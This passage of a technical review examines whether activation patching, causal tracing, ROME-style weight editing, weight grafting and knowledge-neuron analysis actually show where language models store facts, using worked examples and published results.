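In normal runs, the network uses only h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it differs between the landmarks but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero in normal runs. Patching along a mix of the two uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, and the answer changes to Seattle. Fully replacing both h₁ and h₂ leaves the answer unchanged, so the change to Seattle doesn't show that the network normally uses either one.

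Real MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small on sentences like Zhang and Nanda's, in which the model has to work out that John gave something to Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by optimizing the effect of patching it, and patched between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders. The table shows by what percentage each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits:

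| What they patched | MLP activations in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Everything at that location | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the success of such a direction was not evidence that the layer had learned anything.

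The same was true of facts in GPT-2 XL. A learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not without its disconnected part. Replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also found that ROME's weight edits in layers 20 to 35 were approximately equivalent to a closely related intervention on activations, so an edit could work in a layer that never stored the fact.

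### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations normally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that captures this variation will have a disconnected part even if the network uses that direction.

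They illustrate this with h₃ in the three-number network. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector produces only 20 per cent of the original effect. By that test, the one direction the network uses would also count as an illusion.

This objection depends on leaving the vector shortened. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length one. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives patched values of (−1, 0.8, −0.6) for the Colosseum and an output of 1, which is the full effect. Rescaling doesn't make the problem worse here, although Wu and colleagues expected it to. But the rescaled test doesn't give Makelov and colleagues much support either, because the mix of h₁ and h₂ also passes it. Replacing all of h₁ and h₂ is the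 better check in this network.

The reply's criticism of the experiments is stronger. The learned direction in the MLP layer changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that halves the logit difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

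Wu and colleagues also object that the factual experiment learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce. They recommend learning directions from many facts and testing them on others. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that the direction explains how GPT-2 XL recalls cities, but it also supports the warning that an effective injection can be uninformative.

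The two sides disagreed little in practice. Geiger is also an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel each other out, which would be another explanation for why a direction has an effect that replacing the whole location does not. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it is unlikely to be common.

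Comparison with the whole location is still a useful control for the question of storage. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without changing the activation by an unusually large amount. Checking the size of a patch would therefore not rule out the problem. This is less of a concern for entity cells, because Yona and colleagues selected them for their activity on ordinary prompts and did not optimize a direction to produce answers. Injections at many times the normal strength could still have effects that never occur in an ordinary run.

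### Transplanting weights token by token

Finetuning, or training an existing model further on new text, provides the pair of models needed to test weights. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025), the researchers invented 1,000 films with real actors, so that the pairs of co-stars were new facts. They wrote about 10,000 short texts from these films and finetuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on them. They then tested prompts of the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", counting an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the model's top five next tokens.

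Their method copies finetuned weights into the pretrained model for some tokens and not others. For each token t and weight matrix c, γ_c(t) is 1 if the model uses the finetuned matrix and 0 if it uses the pretrained one. The software swaps in the chosen matrices, processes the token through all the layers, saves its attention keys and values, and restores the pretrained matrices before the next token. Later tokens can use the saved keys and values, including those computed with finetuned weights. Unlike activation patching, this doesn't overwrite information the model has already computed.

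In the simplest version, the researchers swapped all the weights at the chosen tokens:

| Tokens processed with finetuned weights | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as high as in the finetuned model |
| First actor's name only | Partly recovered in some cases, most strongly in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | About halfway in Gemma, weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
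| Every token except these | Close to zero |

The first row shows that finetuned weights at the two places together are almost sufficient. The last row shows that they are needed at one or both. These places are positions in a sentence, and the same weight matrices process every token, so the experiment shows at which positions the finetuned weights are needed but not which of those weights hold the new facts.

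Finetuning teaches a model both the facts and the skill of completing this type of sentence, so Nief and colleagues had to separate the two to find out which matrices mattered. They trained a "task model" on sentences that always named the actors in one order and a "relation model" on both orders. They then tested the order that the task model had not seen. Because models often fail to reverse a relation learned in one direction, the task model could not give the answer even though it had learned the format.

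The researchers copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying only the MLP layers and the attention output matrices worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights. (An output matrix converts the results of a layer's attention heads into a contribution to the residual stream.) Copying the MLP layers and output matrices from just the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the finetuned model's performance. Leaving out the output matrices made the results clearly worse, so the MLP layers alone were not sufficient.

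They also built a hybrid on top of the pretrained model. It used the task model's attention weights at the actor's name and the last token. At the last token, it also used the relation model's output matrices and MLP layers from the second half of the network. The hybrid recovered well over half of the performance. Moving the late output and MLP weights had largely transferred the new facts, but the model also needed attention weights trained on the task.

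This result is much more direct evidence about storage in weights than an injected activation. It also differs from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' finding that blocking attention did more damage than removing MLP contributions. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which replaces a computation without deleting earlier results. The kind of fact may also matter, because a small model may store facts learned from repeated templates during finetuning in different weights from facts learned from varied text during its original training.

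To address part of this concern, the researchers finetuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewordings of each. The first actor's name and the last token were again almost sufficient together, but each was weaker alone than with the invented films. Each was also weaker alone when the finetuning on the invented films was gentler.

The location is large in all these tests. Even the last quarter of a model's output matrices and MLP layers contains many millions of weights, and the copied weights include the changes for all 1,000 films. Isolating the weights for one pair of co-stars would require finetuning on that pair alone or finding its share of the total change.

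## Editability: whether changing the part changes the fact

A part L of a network is editable for a fact (s, r, o) if a change of weights confined to L makes the model give a different object, o*, for the same subject and relation. Let θ be all the model's weights, and let Δ be a change that is zero everywhere outside L. Then L is editable for the fact if some Δ gives

argmax_w P(w | x; θ + Δ) = o*

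on prompts x that ask for the fact. As with necessity, the test is trivial for a large enough part.

Many researchers have treated a successful edit as evidence of storage. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The edit changed weights at L and nowhere else.
2. The edited model gives the new object for this subject and relation, in more than one wording.
3. Its answers about other subjects stay the same.
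4. An edit confined to L can do all this only if L held the old fact.

If all four are true, L held the old fact. The experimenter chooses which weights to change and can measure the model's answers, so three of the four can be checked. The fourth, that an edit works only where the old fact was, is an assumption. Researchers still use it, or something close to it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a mainstream family of methods, called locate-then-edit, that first identify where the model stores a fact and then update the weights there. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks the layer whose MLP neurons respond most strongly to the prompt, on the view that different layers hold different knowledge.

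### ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their claim about storage with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It writes a new key and value into the second weight matrix of a single MLP layer, in three steps.

The first step is to find the subject's key. The researchers have the model generate 50 random texts of two to ten tokens, put the subject after each one, and record the neuron activations at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. The key k* is the average of these activations. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the subject.

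To find the new value, the software uses gradient descent to search for a vector z that makes the model answer with the new object when z replaces the layer's output at that position. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The result is v*, and no weights have changed yet.

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

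W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the output the researchers want minus the output the matrix gives now. The added matrix has rank one, so for any input it adds a multiple of the same vector Λ. The multiple is the dot product of the input with C⁻¹k*, and the division in Λ scales the addition so that W′k* is exactly v*.

C protects the other facts in the matrix. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the layer receives on ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Take the overlapping keys (0.6, 0.8) for the Space Needle and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. An edit has to lower the second output for the Space Needle by 2, which turns Seattle into Rome. The table compares the edit without C and with C computed from these two keys:

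| | Added matrix, first row | Added matrix, second row | Change for the Space Needle | Change for the Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 0, 0 | −1.2, −1.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| With C | 0, 0 | 0, −2.5 | −2 | 0 |

With C, the edit responds to the direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to the Colosseum's key. If a layer has so many keys that no direction is at right angles to all of them except the edited one, the formula minimizes the total squared disturbance.

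To score an edit on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues asked whether the new object had become more probable than the old one. The efficacy score is the percentage of edits for which this was true on the original prompt, and the paraphrase score is the same for reworded prompts. The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true object was still the more probable of the two. These are the results for 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL:

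| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. In GPT-J, it scored 99.9 on efficacy, 99.1 on paraphrase and 78.9 on neighborhood, compared with a neighborhood score of 83.0 before editing. Editing knowledge neurons worked badly, but the experiment used only one method, which added a scaled word vector to each neuron's weights. The edits may have failed because of that method rather than because the location was wrong.

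Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the subject's last token. Edits at middle layers generalized best, with a peak at layer 18, near the tracing peak at layer 15. They concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts, but they also conjectured that any one of those layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit to one middle layer could succeed even if the old fact was stored in another.

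MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its update over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) treats ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that local changes can edit at least some forms of knowledge. This is a weaker claim than saying that the knowledge was stored where the changes were made.

### Success under realistic testing

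The efficacy score requires only that the model give the new object a higher probability than the old one, not that it produce the new object. Later studies used stricter measures and still reported nearly perfect results, but in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute these results largely to how researchers ran the tests. Under realistic conditions, the success rate was 38.5 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent in the usual tests.

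QAEdit is a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three collections of general-knowledge questions. Researchers used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers to these questions, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). In the usual test, called teacher forcing, the software checks the model's prediction for each token of the answer, then supplies the correct token before the model predicts the next one, even if the model began with the wrong name. It also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything false that the model would have added. In the realistic test, the model wrote its own answer until it reached a natural stopping point, and another language model judged the result.

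ROME's success rate fell less than that of most methods. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the success rate of a slightly corrected version of ROME fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent on QAEdit and from 99.6 to 83.6 per cent on CounterFact. These figures are for one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods tested had an average success rate of only about 10 per cent.

The lower rates matter to an engineer who wants to correct a model. They do less to weaken the argument for storage, because ROME still changed most of the CounterFact answers, and those successes need an explanation.

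### An edit to an empty matrix

We can build a counterexample by pairing the two-fact matrix W, which returns v₁ = (1, 1) for the Space Needle and v₂ = (1, −1) for the Colosseum, with a second matrix, A, that has the same dimensions but is all zeros. Both matrices receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs, as a transformer adds contributions to the residual stream. A always outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to either answer.

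The new value v* is (1, −1), which stands for Rome. With the original perpendicular keys, k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₂ = (0.8, −0.6), adding (v* − v₁)k₁ᵀ to A changes its second row to (−1.2, −1.6) and leaves its first row at zero.

| | Output of W | Output of A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, before the edit | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1), Seattle |
| Space Needle, after the edit | (1, 1) | (0, −2) | (1, −1), Rome |
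| Colosseum, before the edit | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1), Rome |
| Colosseum, after the edit | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1), Rome |

The edit succeeds completely, since the network now places the Space Needle in Rome under any wording that leads to the key k₁, and its answer about the Colosseum stays the same. But A stored nothing before the edit. W held the old fact and still does, since deleting A would make the network answer Seattle again. The edit shows that A can store a fact, because A now stores the new one.

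ROME's formula would produce this same edit. A currently outputs zero, it has to output v* − v₁ = (0, −2) for the network to answer Rome, and C makes no difference when the keys are at right angles. The calculation doesn't require the matrix to have contained a fact beforehand. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* notes, the method starts from the observation that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory.

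Some real editing methods work like this example. GRACE and WISE leave a model's original weights alone and put the new information into added modules. These modules did not exist when the model learned the old facts, so they cannot have stored those facts. In the usual tests on CounterFact, Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 99.8 per cent for GRACE and 99.9 per cent for WISE in Llama-2-7b-chat. In realistic tests, the rates fell to 1.3 and 52.1 per cent, mainly because the edited models added false information after a correct answer. GRACE is therefore a poor example of a successful edit, but WISE still changed about half of the answers.

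A supporter of ROME could reply that a trained network has no empty matrices, and that edits might still work better in a layer that holds the fact than in one that doesn't. Experiments on real models can test whether they do.

### Edit success and causal tracing

Hase and colleagues ran the test on the 652 CounterFact facts they had traced in GPT-J. If edits work best where a fact is stored, and causal tracing finds that location, then editing a fact at a layer with a large tracing effect should work better than editing it at a layer with a small one.

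They edited each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. To measure success, they used a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p_after(o*) − p_before(o*)) / (1 − p_before(o*))

An edit that raised the probability of "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.90 would score 0.90. The researchers measured the tracing effect by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and taking the largest recovery at any token.

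At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a larger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then used regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. R² is the share of the variation in scores that each prediction accounts for:

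| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added 0.1 per cent.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 0.947 may therefore reflect the drop at the last layer, and the other scores may have varied too little for tracing to predict them. But the result held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or zeroing in place of tracing. It also held for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

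The high scores make it hard to infer storage from editing. If a successful edit showed that a layer stored the fact, nearly every layer of GPT-J would store nearly every fact.

Hase and colleagues also considered that inserting a false answer might be the wrong task. Someone who wants to erase or strengthen a fact might have more use for its location. They designed four variants, the last of which closely imitates causal tracing. The example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain:

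| Task | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Hidden by noise | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of finetuning. In these tests the layer explained less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 per cent. The link was strongest for fact forcing with finetuning, and even there an editor would have done better to ignore the traces and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

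The most surprising result may be that a fact can be erased from the network's output without changing the matrix that produces it. Adding −v₁k₁ᵀ to A brings the network's output for the Space Needle to (0, 0), so Seattle is gone from the output although W still produces it. Cancelling a fact downstream or alongside has the same effect on the output as removing it.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions: where activations carry information about the answer during a run, and where changing the weights would best alter the model's output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information gathered in others, writing, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing may still correctly show where a fact is stored, but a successful edit does not confirm it.

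Tracing may instead be the faulty measure, since it concerns activations and may find only where a fact passes through. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, because nobody knew where GPT-J stored the 652 facts. It also covers only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Under either reading, the agreement that Meng and colleagues found between tracing and editing is weak evidence of where facts are stored. They compared averages, and the middle layers could be the best place to write new facts in general, wherever the old ones were.

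### Whether different facts have different best layers

Newer work supports the idea that some layers are good places to write facts in general. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that did best on average. On CounterFact, the success rate was 100 per cent with each fact's own best layer and at least 98.7 per cent with the single layer. On a set of biographies, the gap was wider, at up to 7.6 percentage points. Some gap was to be expected, because choosing the best layer for each fact can never do worse on this measure.

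Within each model, the best layers to edit were much the same for all five datasets, but their depth varied between models. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed over the layers. The pattern fits at least as well with the view that the best layer depends on how easily a change there reaches the output. The traces in GPT-J peaked at different layers for different facts, so if the best layer to edit were the one where a fact is stored, the best layers should have differed too.

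The choice of layer matters, especially for rewordings. On a set of general-knowledge questions, edits to random layers in GPT-2 XL succeeded on 85.4 per cent of the original prompts and 59.2 per cent of rewordings. Datta and colleagues used gradients, without any trial edits, to predict the best layer, and edits there succeeded on 98.5 and 81.5 per cent. In LLaMA2-7B, edits to random layers already succeeded on 95.8 per cent of the original prompts. Layers chosen by causal tracing also did better than random ones, but not as well as those Datta and colleagues predicted.

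Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, finetuning LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 new answers at each of 160 places. In each of the 32 layers, they separately trained the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. They did the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Training nearly any of these places, including attention weights and layers far from any tracing peak, gave almost perfect success on the edited questions. Success on reworded versions of those questions varied more. It was highest when they trained early layers, roughly 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers, and rose again slightly around layers 20 to 25.

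They infer that the capacity to acquire knowledge is spread widely through a model. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't show where the model kept the old answers, because a place that can take in a new fact need not have held the old one. Each edit also competed for space with 999 others, so the results show which places can take in many facts but reveal little about any single fact.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the measured difference between editing sites can depend on the test. In a Gemma3 model that handles images and text, success on the edited prompts was 94.8 per cent when the last three layers were edited and 95.2 per cent when the layers were chosen by tracing. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the figures were 70.9 and 75.0 per cent.

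### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case in which editing seemed to give excellent evidence for a location that turned out to be arbitrary. They targeted truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and scored answers on whether they were both truthful and informative.

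The experiment began with an existing method, which used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding a fixed vector at each of those heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads initially looked special.

But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor vector. To compare the places themselves, Wang and Veitch wanted the best possible edit at each. They trained a rank-one change to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs in each layer, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, and allowed it to write only through the selected heads. In the residual stream, such a change adds

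⟨a, o⟩ Wb

where o contains the outputs of the layer's heads, W is the output matrix, b is the vector the edit adds, and the dot product ⟨a, o⟩ sets how strongly it does so for each input. This makes a change of weights equivalent to an edit of activations, with a strength that depends on the input.

With optimal edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training with no restriction on heads, and in many cases the 16 random heads did too. The researchers then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that matched unrestricted training, though none of the five had a good probe. If five separate heads each fully control truthfulness, an effective edit at one of them cannot show that truthfulness is located there.

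The experiment applies only partly to facts. Truthfulness is a general behaviour, and a single adjustment could shift many answers at once, whereas an edit to the Space Needle's city has to affect one subject and no others. It may be much easier to find a random location that can change truthfulness than one that can change a single fact. The edits were also not fully local. The restriction applied only to b, so an edit that wrote through a single head could still set its strength from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

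The study does expose a flaw in many comparisons between locations. A weak edit can make one location look special because the editing method suits it, and the difference can disappear when every location gets the best available edit. Wang and Veitch accept that an effective edit trivially shows that the behaviour can be changed from that location. But they see no useful sense in which the behaviour is located there if editing a random location works just as well.

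### Edits to fact-lookup layers

The most substantial reply is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). Guo, Syed and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that editing the parts it selects often worked no better than updating the whole model. But they attribute this to the selection method, because tracing ranks parts by their effect on the output and so may rank those that extract an answer above those that supply it.

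They therefore looked for the layers that add the fact to the subject's vector, which they call fact-lookup layers. One of their datasets links 1,567 athletes to basketball, baseball or American football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. This method needs a small set of possible answers, so for CounterFact they worked backwards from the answer's logit. They first identified the parts of the model that affected the logit directly, then the MLP layers that affected it most through those parts.

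Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by finetuning either the fact-lookup layers, the traced parts or random parts, with the same number of trainable weights in each case. Training rewarded the new answers and penalized changes to other facts and to general text. In the main test, they gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport.

The differences between sites appeared when the researchers changed the form of the question. They had made every edit using a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". When they asked for the same fact in a multiple-choice question, only edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent, outperforming edits at the other sites by more than 40 per cent. On CounterFact too, edits to these layers held up best when the question was multiple-choice or reworded.

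They also tested whether the old facts were still somewhere in the model. After an edit, they retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked it about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers when the edit had changed traced parts, but only about 20 per cent when it had changed the fact-lookup layers. Learning one athlete's sport should reveal little about another's, so a high recovery rate suggests that the edit had hidden the old facts without removing them.

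Their third piece of evidence is weaker. After edits to traced parts, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, but after edits to fact-lookup layers they mostly found the new one. Some of this follows from the order of the layers, since an edit late in the network cannot change the activations before it and so leaves the original sport readable there.

Replacing the sport of every basketball player with golf, and doing the same for the other two sports, worked about equally well at most sites. Wang and Veitch's experiment would lead one to expect this. A single rule covers all the players of one sport, and many parts of a network could apply it, whereas 64 separate corrections require information about each athlete.

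The results show that sites differ in ways a simple success rate does not capture, but they are less conclusive about storage. An early edit changes the subject's vector before any later part of the model uses it, so the edit should work across many forms of question even if the edited weights never contained the fact. The matrix A would be mistaken for a fact-lookup layer if it were at the right depth. Yang and Tang's group also found that early layers generalized best, and they had not chosen those layers for any particular facts. Guo and colleagues used random MLP layers as a control, and these did worse, but the random layers came from all depths, so depth could explain the difference.

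Another of their experiments comes closer to testing storage. They trained a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged, and compared sites with equal numbers of masked weights. The fact-lookup layers again gave the most robust results. A mask would have no effect on the matrix A, where every weight is already zero, so this test can at least rule out an empty site. It can't rule out every site that lacks the fact, because zeroing a well-chosen set of weights in a nonzero matrix can also create a new output.

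### What a fair comparison of sites would need

An edit at one place can show only that the place is editable. To support a claim about storage, researchers would have to compare it with edits at other places, using the same number of trainable weights, the same limit on the size of the change, and the same effort in tuning. Wang and Veitch's heads stopped looking special once every head got an equally good edit. The comparison should include other parts at the same depth, such as the attention weights in the same layers. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an advantage of editing early layers for evidence that those layers hold the fact.

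Equal budgets would not be enough on their own. Adding the matrix (v* − v₁)k₁ᵀ to either W or A changes the answer from Seattle to Rome, so the two edits have the same size and the same effect on every answer. But adding it to W removes the network's only record that the Space Needle is in Seattle, while adding it to A leaves that record intact. Researchers can look for a surviving record by retraining on related facts, as Guo and colleagues did, or by asking in forms that the edit did not cover.

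The comparison also needs more than one fact. Suppose causal tracing and ablation both place the Space Needle's city in layer 5 and the Colosseum's in layer 17. If storage determines where edits work, the Space Needle edit should be more robust at layer 5 and the Colosseum edit at layer 17. If both edits are more robust at layer 5, that layer is probably just easier to edit. Datta and colleagues' results resemble the second outcome, but they chose each fact's best layer by success on the edited prompt, the measure that differs least between sites. None of these studies made the comparison fact by fact with equal budgets, matched depths and a check for the old answer.

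## Paraphrases and reversed relations

All the tests so far depend on knowing which prompts are about the same fact. "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The city that has the Space Needle is" are about the same fact, because Seattle could not be the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other. "Starbucks opened its first shop in the city of" has the same answer but is about a different fact, since Seattle would still be correct if someone moved the Space Needle to Portland. "To visit the Space Needle, book a flight to" is a borderline case, because a traveller could sensibly fly to a nearby city instead.

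If a model uses different parts of its network to answer two prompts about the same fact, it may hold two copies of the fact, or one copy that it reaches by two routes. An engineer correcting the fact would have to change both copies in the first case but only one in the second.

### How many neurons the rewordings share

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same knowledge neurons. They searched for neurons separately for each prompt, using rewordings from ParaRel in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Dai and colleagues had kept only the neurons that recurred across many rewordings, so their lists could not show how much the rest varied.

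A fact's consistency score is

(neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

Suppose the search finds the neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 7, 8, 9} for three prompts. Two of the nine neurons appear for more than one prompt, so the score is 0.22. Counting only neurons that appear for every prompt would give 0.11. Chen and colleagues chose the more lenient version so that errors in the search would matter less.

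They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold, and repeated the analysis with three search methods. The table gives the percentage of facts that all three methods classed as inconsistent:

| Model | Fixed threshold | Threshold chosen to separate the scores best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 53 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55 | 70 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77 | 70 |

These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. With the fixed threshold in LLaMA3-8B, inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03, and consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues sorted the facts into these two groups by the same score, so the highly significant difference they report between the groups was guaranteed. Some of the low overlap may be noise in the search. Comparing two prompts that differ only by a comma would show how much.

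They then erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, where higher scores are better and perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on the prompt | Success on rewordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one prompt | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
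| Inconsistent | Those for one prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Those for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing one prompt's neurons hardly affected the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings did affect them, but it also damaged unrelated answers and the model's general performance. Some of that damage may come from erasing more neurons, since wordings that share few neurons have more in total. Erasure also had a low success rate on the original prompt throughout, so the selected neurons were often not necessary even for the wording used to select them.

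### Neurons for queries and the role of attention

Chen and colleagues propose that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons belong to the query rather than the fact. They call this query localization. To test it, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons and measured the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, changing a prompt's own neurons had a much larger effect than changing the neurons found for the other wordings, even all of them together.

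The other half of the proposal is that attention selects which neurons become active. Chen and colleagues found token positions that received unusually high attention from a given head, then lowered or raised that attention. Lowering it reduced the activations of the prompt's knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer. The activations of neurons for other wordings, and of random neurons, changed little. Raising the attention had much less effect on the answer, presumably because the right neurons were already active. They conclude that attention selects knowledge rather than storing it.

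The claim about selection is plausible, since the MLP layers at the end of a prompt depend on attention for information about the subject. But it doesn't follow that attention stores nothing, because lowering attention to the subject would also suppress heads like those Geva, Bastings and colleagues found, whose own weights link a subject to its answer.

### Whether different neurons could feed one store

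A defender of localization could reply that neurons specific to one wording only give access to a shared store. Suppose that "The Space Needle is in the city of" activates neuron a and "The city that has the Space Needle is" activates neuron b. Each neuron adds the same key k₁ to the residual stream, and the matrix W from the earlier example maps k₁ to Seattle.

| Change | Answer to the first wording | Answer to the second wording |
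|---|---|---|
| Zero neuron a | Lost | Seattle |
| Zero neuron b | Seattle | Lost |
| Subtract v₁k₁ᵀ from W | Lost | Lost |

Neurons a and b would look like query neurons, although the network stores the fact once.

This reply works only if the shared store is somewhere the search would miss. If the store were a few MLP neurons, the search should have found them for both wordings. In this network, the two neurons that feed W would appear on both lists, with a on one and b on the other, and the consistency score would be 2/4, far higher than the scores in LLaMA3-8B. The store could instead be in attention weights, which the search does not score, or spread over so many neurons that none passes the threshold. It could also be at the subject's last token, if the search looks only at the position of the answer, as Dai and colleagues' search did in BERT.

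One of Chen and colleagues' own results supports the reply. They devised another method of choosing neurons, which rewards a high average score across wordings and penalizes variation between them. Erasing these neurons for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B raised success on rewordings from 0.04 to 0.30, preserved 0.88 of unrelated answers, and increased perplexity by only 9 per cent. Different wordings of these facts therefore shared some neurons that mattered, even though the original lists barely overlapped.

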